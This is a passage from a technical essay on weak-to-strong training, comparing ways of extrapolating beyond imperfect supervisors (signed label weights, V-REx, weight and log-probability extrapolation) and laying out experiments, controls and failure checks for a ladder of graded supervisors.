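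More recent work extrapolates along a single run of reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) used the parameters at steps 0 and 300 to predict those at later steps. Accuracy on a mathematics competition rose until the prediction reached about step 900, which corresponds to γ = 2, and then fell. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) gives a likely reason for the decline. It extrapolated from the first 75 steps and compared the predicted parameters with those that training reached by step 500. The further ahead it extrapolated, the less the predicted change agreed in direction with the real one, and the more it overestimated the size of the change.

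A model's position on a straight line through two others may also not indicate its quality. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) extrapolated between two versions of a code-writing model trained with verifiers of different strictness. Going further in one direction produced fewer programs that ran out of time or memory but more that gave wrong answers. The share of solved problems hardly changed over a wide range, until the model's output broke down. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) found that performance can also drop sharply between the endpoints. A general Qwen model with 7 billion parameters solved 63.4% of a set of programming problems and its coding version solved 68.8%, but a model 40% of the way from the first to the second solved only 18.2%. Knowing which endpoint is better therefore does not show that performance changes steadily along the line.

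### Where the analogy with weighted risks breaks

Unlike weighted labels, preference pairs do not train the student to copy errors that the supervisors share. In the DPO formula, the weights on A and B are γ and −γ, which add to zero, and the remaining weight of one is on the student itself. If A and B always repeat the same myth, their contributions cancel and the student keeps its own answer, whereas labels with weights of 4 and −3 would train it to repeat the myth. A student that is more accurate than both supervisors on some questions can therefore keep that advantage, but the pairs cannot correct it if it also repeats the myth. This protection is only approximate in a real network, because training on one answer also changes others. Contrastive decoding and weight extrapolation lack it, because they start from the better model and keep any errors it shares with the worse one.

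Combining log probabilities also differs from combining labels. Extrapolating from A has the following effects on a question that A answers correctly 40% of the time and B 20%.

| γ | Weight of the correct answer, combined labels | Probability of the correct answer, combined log probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 60% | 64% |
| 3 | 100% | 93% |
| 5 | 140% | 99% |

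Both versions eventually favour the correct answer. But the labels reach exactly 100% at γ = 3, where the errors cancel, and then take impossible values, which show that γ is too large. Log probabilities always produce a valid distribution, so no value of γ cancels the errors exactly and none is visibly too large. There is also no visible sign of a problem when A is the worse supervisor on a question and extrapolation makes the student more and more confident in the wrong answer. The analogy is weaker still for parameters, because a network's answers are not a linear function of its weights.

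Error rates alone therefore cannot determine γ for these methods, although they can for weighted risks. Zheng and colleagues chose γ using a reward model that they had not used to train their models. A separate reward model can detect extrapolation that goes too far only if it does not also reward the trait being exaggerated, such as answer length.

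## Testing whether a student has passed its best supervisor

Nobody appears to have published a test of V-REx or signed risk weights on graded supervisors. The closest evidence comes from experiments that extrapolate between models' next-token probabilities. In *Learning beyond Teacher*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a student write its own answers and trained it at each token towards a target built from a teacher's probabilities. As in contrastive decoding, the target is the teacher's log probabilities plus γ times the amount by which they exceed those of a reference model, which by default is the student before training. When γ was between −1 and 0, the student's scores and answer lengths fell between those of the reference model and the teacher. When γ was positive, the student could outperform its teacher.

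The researchers also trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning in separate domains and used these specialists to teach the original model. They averaged the results over four mathematics and three programming benchmarks. Of the methods they compared, only extrapolation produced a single student that consistently beat all the specialists.

These conditions favour extrapolation, because each specialist is a further-trained copy of the reference model and the direction of improvement is known. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds the difference between a stronger and a weaker model to a third model's scores, and can add several such differences at once. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) uses teachers that score 76.7% and 23.3% on one benchmark. It explains how a teacher that assigns lower probability to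 good reasoning can still help select what the student should learn. All three methods combine token probabilities, so they don't show what a penalty on risks would do.

### Three standards of success

A student could beat the combined labels it trained on, beat the best single supervisor, or match a student trained on true labels. None of these implies another, as simple examples from Li and Cai's error formula show. Suppose a student trained on true labels has a mean squared error of 0.5 because its features cannot fully express the correct answer. A student trained on imperfect supervisors' labels has this error plus whatever part of the supervisors' combined error it can represent.

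| What the student achieves | Best supervisor's error | Combined labels' error | Student's error | Error after training on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats only the combined labels | 1 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Beats only the best supervisor | 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Matches only the student trained on true labels | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first row, a poor supervisor adds a large error that the student filters out, but the student still does worse than if it had copied the good supervisor's answers exactly. In the second, two poor supervisors' errors mostly cancel, so the averaged labels are better than the student's answers. In the last, the student filters out all of the supervisors' error, but its own limitations add more error than it removes.

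Beating the combined labels is a poor target for extrapolation, because negative weights can make those labels arbitrarily bad. Suppose two supervisors have errors $v$ and $2v$, where $v$ has a mean square of 1 and the student cannot represent it. With weights of 12 and −11, the labels have a mean squared error of 100, but the student's error is the same as with any other weights. Li and Cai prove that if the weights only have to add to one, the student's gain over its own labels either has no maximum or is the same for all weights.

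The main result should therefore compare the student's true error with the best supervisor's. A student can pass this test just by averaging out random errors in its labels, so the experiment also needs an ordinary student, trained on the best supervisor's labels alone. Suppose the best supervisor is wrong on 20% of questions, the ordinary student on 16%, an extrapolated student on 12% and a student trained on true labels on 8%. The ordinary student recovers a third of the gap between the best supervisor and the student trained on true labels, and extrapolation raises this to two thirds.

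Detecting small gains requires large test sets. If only the student is right on 6% of questions and only the best supervisor is right on 4%, about 2,000 questions give an 80% chance of detecting the 2-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the two answered different questions, with error rates of 18% and 20%, each would need about 6,000 questions.

### Building a ladder of supervisors

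The supervisors should differ in only one respect, such as model size within one family or the point at which one model's training was stopped. Liu and Alahi (2024), in *Co-Supervised Learning*, stopped training an old image classifier, AlexNet, at different points and used each version to supervise a much stronger vision model. The student recovered a steadily smaller share of the performance gap as the supervisor got worse. Their main method instead assigned each image to the specialist supervisor whose answer was closest to the current student's. This beat a single general supervisor by over 15%, but specialists in different subjects do not form a single series from worse to better, because the direction of improvement changes with the subject.

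Suppose four models of one family have error rates of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The student trains on labels produced by the first three, so the best supervisor, which it has to beat, is the one with a 20% error rate. The experimenter keeps the 10% model and the true labels for testing.

The third training supervisor does little to reduce noise. If we fit a straight line through the three sets of answers and extend it to zero error, the weights are about 1.83, 0.33 and −1.17, and the variance is 4.8 times that of the best supervisor alone. Using only the 20% and 40% models, with weights of 2 and −1, gives 5 times. But we can use the third supervisor to check whether the quality axis is straight. On each kind of question, the 30% model should give each answer about as often as the average of the other two. If the 20% and 40% models answer yes 60% and 80% of the time, the 30% model should answer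 yes about 70% of the time. If it answers yes only 50% of the time, a straight line does not fit that kind of question. This check requires no true labels, but it cannot detect an error that all three share.

As a second check, extrapolating from the 30% model through the 20% model with γ = 1 should reproduce the held-out 10% model's answers on each kind of question. This tests the direction of the extrapolation better than its distance, because the γ that best matches the 10% model is 1, while cancelling the errors requires a γ of 2.

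With some true labels, we can also estimate the largest possible gain before training anything. For each kind of question, we compute how often the combined labels give the correct answer, then count the questions for which this rate rises above or falls below 50% as γ grows. If the rate rises above 50% for 6% of questions and falls below it for 4%, a student that learns the more likely answer can gain at most 2 percentage points.

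One artificial ladder worth building has supervisors that repeat known myths at rates of 60% and 80%. Signed weights have to work there, so a failure would point to a fault in the training code or too few labels. On another ladder, where supervisors make only random errors, signed weights should not beat ordinary training on plenty of labels from the best supervisor.

### More time as a quality axis

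Human supervisors could form a ladder if the same people answered the same questions with more time. For *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues collected about 25,000 such judgments from more than 800 people. In one task, participants estimated which of two quantities was larger, for example whether the driving distance from London to Amsterdam is less than 371 miles. They gave a probability within 15 seconds, then could revise it for another 60 seconds, and then for another 180. In the other task, they judged political statements using a search engine, with periods of 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

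Slow judgments were more accurate, but by less than the researchers had hoped. Many people started near 50% and became more confident either way. Extrapolating such a change usually makes no difference to a student that picks the likelier answer. It helps when people still favour the wrong answer after more time but have moved towards the right one. If they give the correct answer an average probability of 30% after 15 seconds and 40% after four minutes, the correct answer becomes the likelier one once γ exceeds 1. Evans and colleagues found that people rarely favoured the wrong answer overall, so there were few such questions.

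The researchers then tried to predict the slow judgments, mostly from fast ones. In the hardest version, 90% of the training examples had only a fast judgment. On the estimation task, the best methods had a mean squared error of about 0.11, compared with 0.138 for always answering 50%. Giving the true answer with full confidence did worse than both, with an error of 0.216, because the slow judgments were themselves hesitant and sometimes wrong. Scoring students against the top rung of a ladder, instead of true labels, could likewise penalise a student for being right.

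Evans and colleagues consider their data set unsuitable as a test bed and recommend tasks in which each bit of extra work improves the answer slightly. They also recommend more judgments per person, practice questions and a much larger set of questions, since their own set had fewer than 2,500 for each task. A new experiment should record the time people actually spend, because participants could stop early and some "slow" judgments took 30 seconds or less.

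### Comparisons and controls

On the ladder with training supervisors at 40%, 30% and 20%, the experiment would include the following training runs.

| Training | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Best supervisor's labels alone | Measures the gain from averaging out random errors |
| All labels with equal weight (ERM) | Shows what ordinary pooling achieves |
| Learned weights of zero or more | Shows the best that mixtures can do |
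| V-REx, β from 0 to 10,000 | Tests the variance penalty |
| Signed weights on the 20% and 40% models, γ from 0 to 3 | Tests deliberate extrapolation |
| Signed weights with the order reversed | Tests whether the direction matters |
| Signed weights with the order shuffled | Tests whether large weights help for another reason |
| True labels | Sets the ceiling |

RAVEN, from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025), is a strong baseline for the learned weights. It learns how to combine several weak models while it trains the student. In the paper's experiments, ordinary training on weak labels often left the student worse than its supervisors when the data shifted. RAVEN outperformed other methods by over 30% on shifted data and at least matched them on familiar data. It gave more accurate weak models higher weights, so it can apparently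 find the better supervisors without being told which they are. In this experiment, its weights should be kept at or above zero, so that if signed weights do better, negative weighting is the likely reason.

If training counts mistakes and the student cannot identify the labeller, the formula for the collapse to guessing predicts that the best student under V-REx on this ladder is always right up to β = 45. Its predicted true error then rises to 27.5% at β = 100 and 47.8% at β = 1,000. Qiao and Low report that the better-performing models in practice usually have penalty strengths above 100. Their objective averages the risks instead of adding them, so with three supervisors those strengths correspond to β above 300, where the predicted true error is at least 42.5%. An experimenter who copied the usual settings would see only the collapse, so the search should include several values below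 45.

Reversing the order, as Geng and colleagues did with preference pairs, puts a weight of 2 on the 40% model and −1 on the 20% model. The combined labels have an error rate of 60%, which is worse than guessing on yes-or-no questions. In the shuffled control, a coin toss decides for each question which model gets the weight of 2. The error rate averages 30%, the same as an equal mixture, but the large weights remain. If a student trained this way does as well as one trained with the correct order, the gain did not come from knowing which supervisor is better.

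Every method needs the same budget for choosing its settings. If the experimenter uses 200 true labels to pick γ, they should also use those labels to pick ERM's stopping time and, separately, to train another student directly. Each configuration also needs several runs with different random seeds.

### How failures would show

If V-REx pushes the student towards guessing, true error rises as β increases, while the gaps between the student's risks shrink. With log loss, the experiment should also record the student's confidence, which may fall before true error rises.

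We can find shared errors by sorting the test questions by how many supervisors get them wrong. Extrapolation should give no gain on questions where every supervisor is always wrong. If the student improves there, the cause is probably knowledge from its pretraining, and a student trained on the best supervisor alone should show a similar improvement. Each supervisor should answer every test question several times, because with only one answer each, three supervisors with independent error rates of 20%, 30% and 40% would all be wrong on 2.4% of questions by chance.

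As γ increases, accuracy may rise to a peak and then fall, because larger weights amplify noise or because they do more harm on questions where the supposedly better supervisor is worse. Repeating the experiment with four times as many labels can separate these explanations. If noise causes the decline, the peak should move to a larger γ, but more labels will not remove a decline caused by questions where that supervisor is worse.

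Copying is easiest to detect from overlapping mistakes. If a student is wrong on 15% of yes-or-no questions and a supervisor on 20%, independent errors would coincide on 3% of questions. An overlap of 12% would suggest that the student has learned the supervisor's mistakes, although some questions may be hard for both. A student that can recognise the labeller may copy whichever supervisor it thinks labelled the question. To test for this, the experimenter can check whether the student's answer changes when the same question is presented in the style of each supervisor's data.

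### Data sets that flatter the method

Even a well-controlled experiment can mislead if its questions are too convenient. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested methods for getting true answers from language models on tasks that people cannot supervise. Some of these methods used no labels. Others used easy-to-hard generalization, in which a model learns from labels on easy questions and then answers harder ones. The methods either prompted Llama models or trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. The paper did not test weak-to-strong training, but the weaknesses it found could also affect a ladder of supervisors.

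Several methods did well on ordinary grade-school mathematics problems but did worse when the researchers added a conspicuous feature unrelated to correctness, such as sycophancy or unusual punctuation. On political statements, most methods picked up the speaker's political leaning even when the prompt clearly asked about truth. A ladder has the same weakness if better supervisors differ from worse ones in some irrelevant habit. If the best supervisor chooses the longer answer 60% of the time and the worst 50%, extrapolating with a γ of 2 raises the rate to 80%. The test set should include many questions on which the habit and the correct answer disagree.

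Canavan and colleagues also varied the balance of the training data. In one task, the model had to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones, and 50%, 99% or 100% of the training data were safe. Unsupervised methods did poorly even on balanced data, and often did worse on unbalanced data. When threats are rare, overall accuracy can also make a useless student look successful. Suppose 1% of sequences are malicious, and the best supervisor misses 40% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. Its error rate is about 1.4%. A student that calls everything safe has an error rate of 1%, so it beats the supervisor but detects no threats. The experiment should report missed threats and false alarms separately.

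The last test mixed mathematics problems with political claims that have no agreed answer. The methods were often at least as confident about the political claims as about the mathematics. One prompting method, which repeatedly relabelled its own examples, ended up treating all the politically liberal answers as correct. Signed weights could cause the same problem. If the best supervisor takes one side of a contested question 60% of the time and the worst takes it 50% of the time, a γ of 3 raises the share to 90%, although neither supervisor strongly favoured that side. Including such questions would show whether a student that had passed its best supervisor on factual questions had also become overconfident on contested ones.
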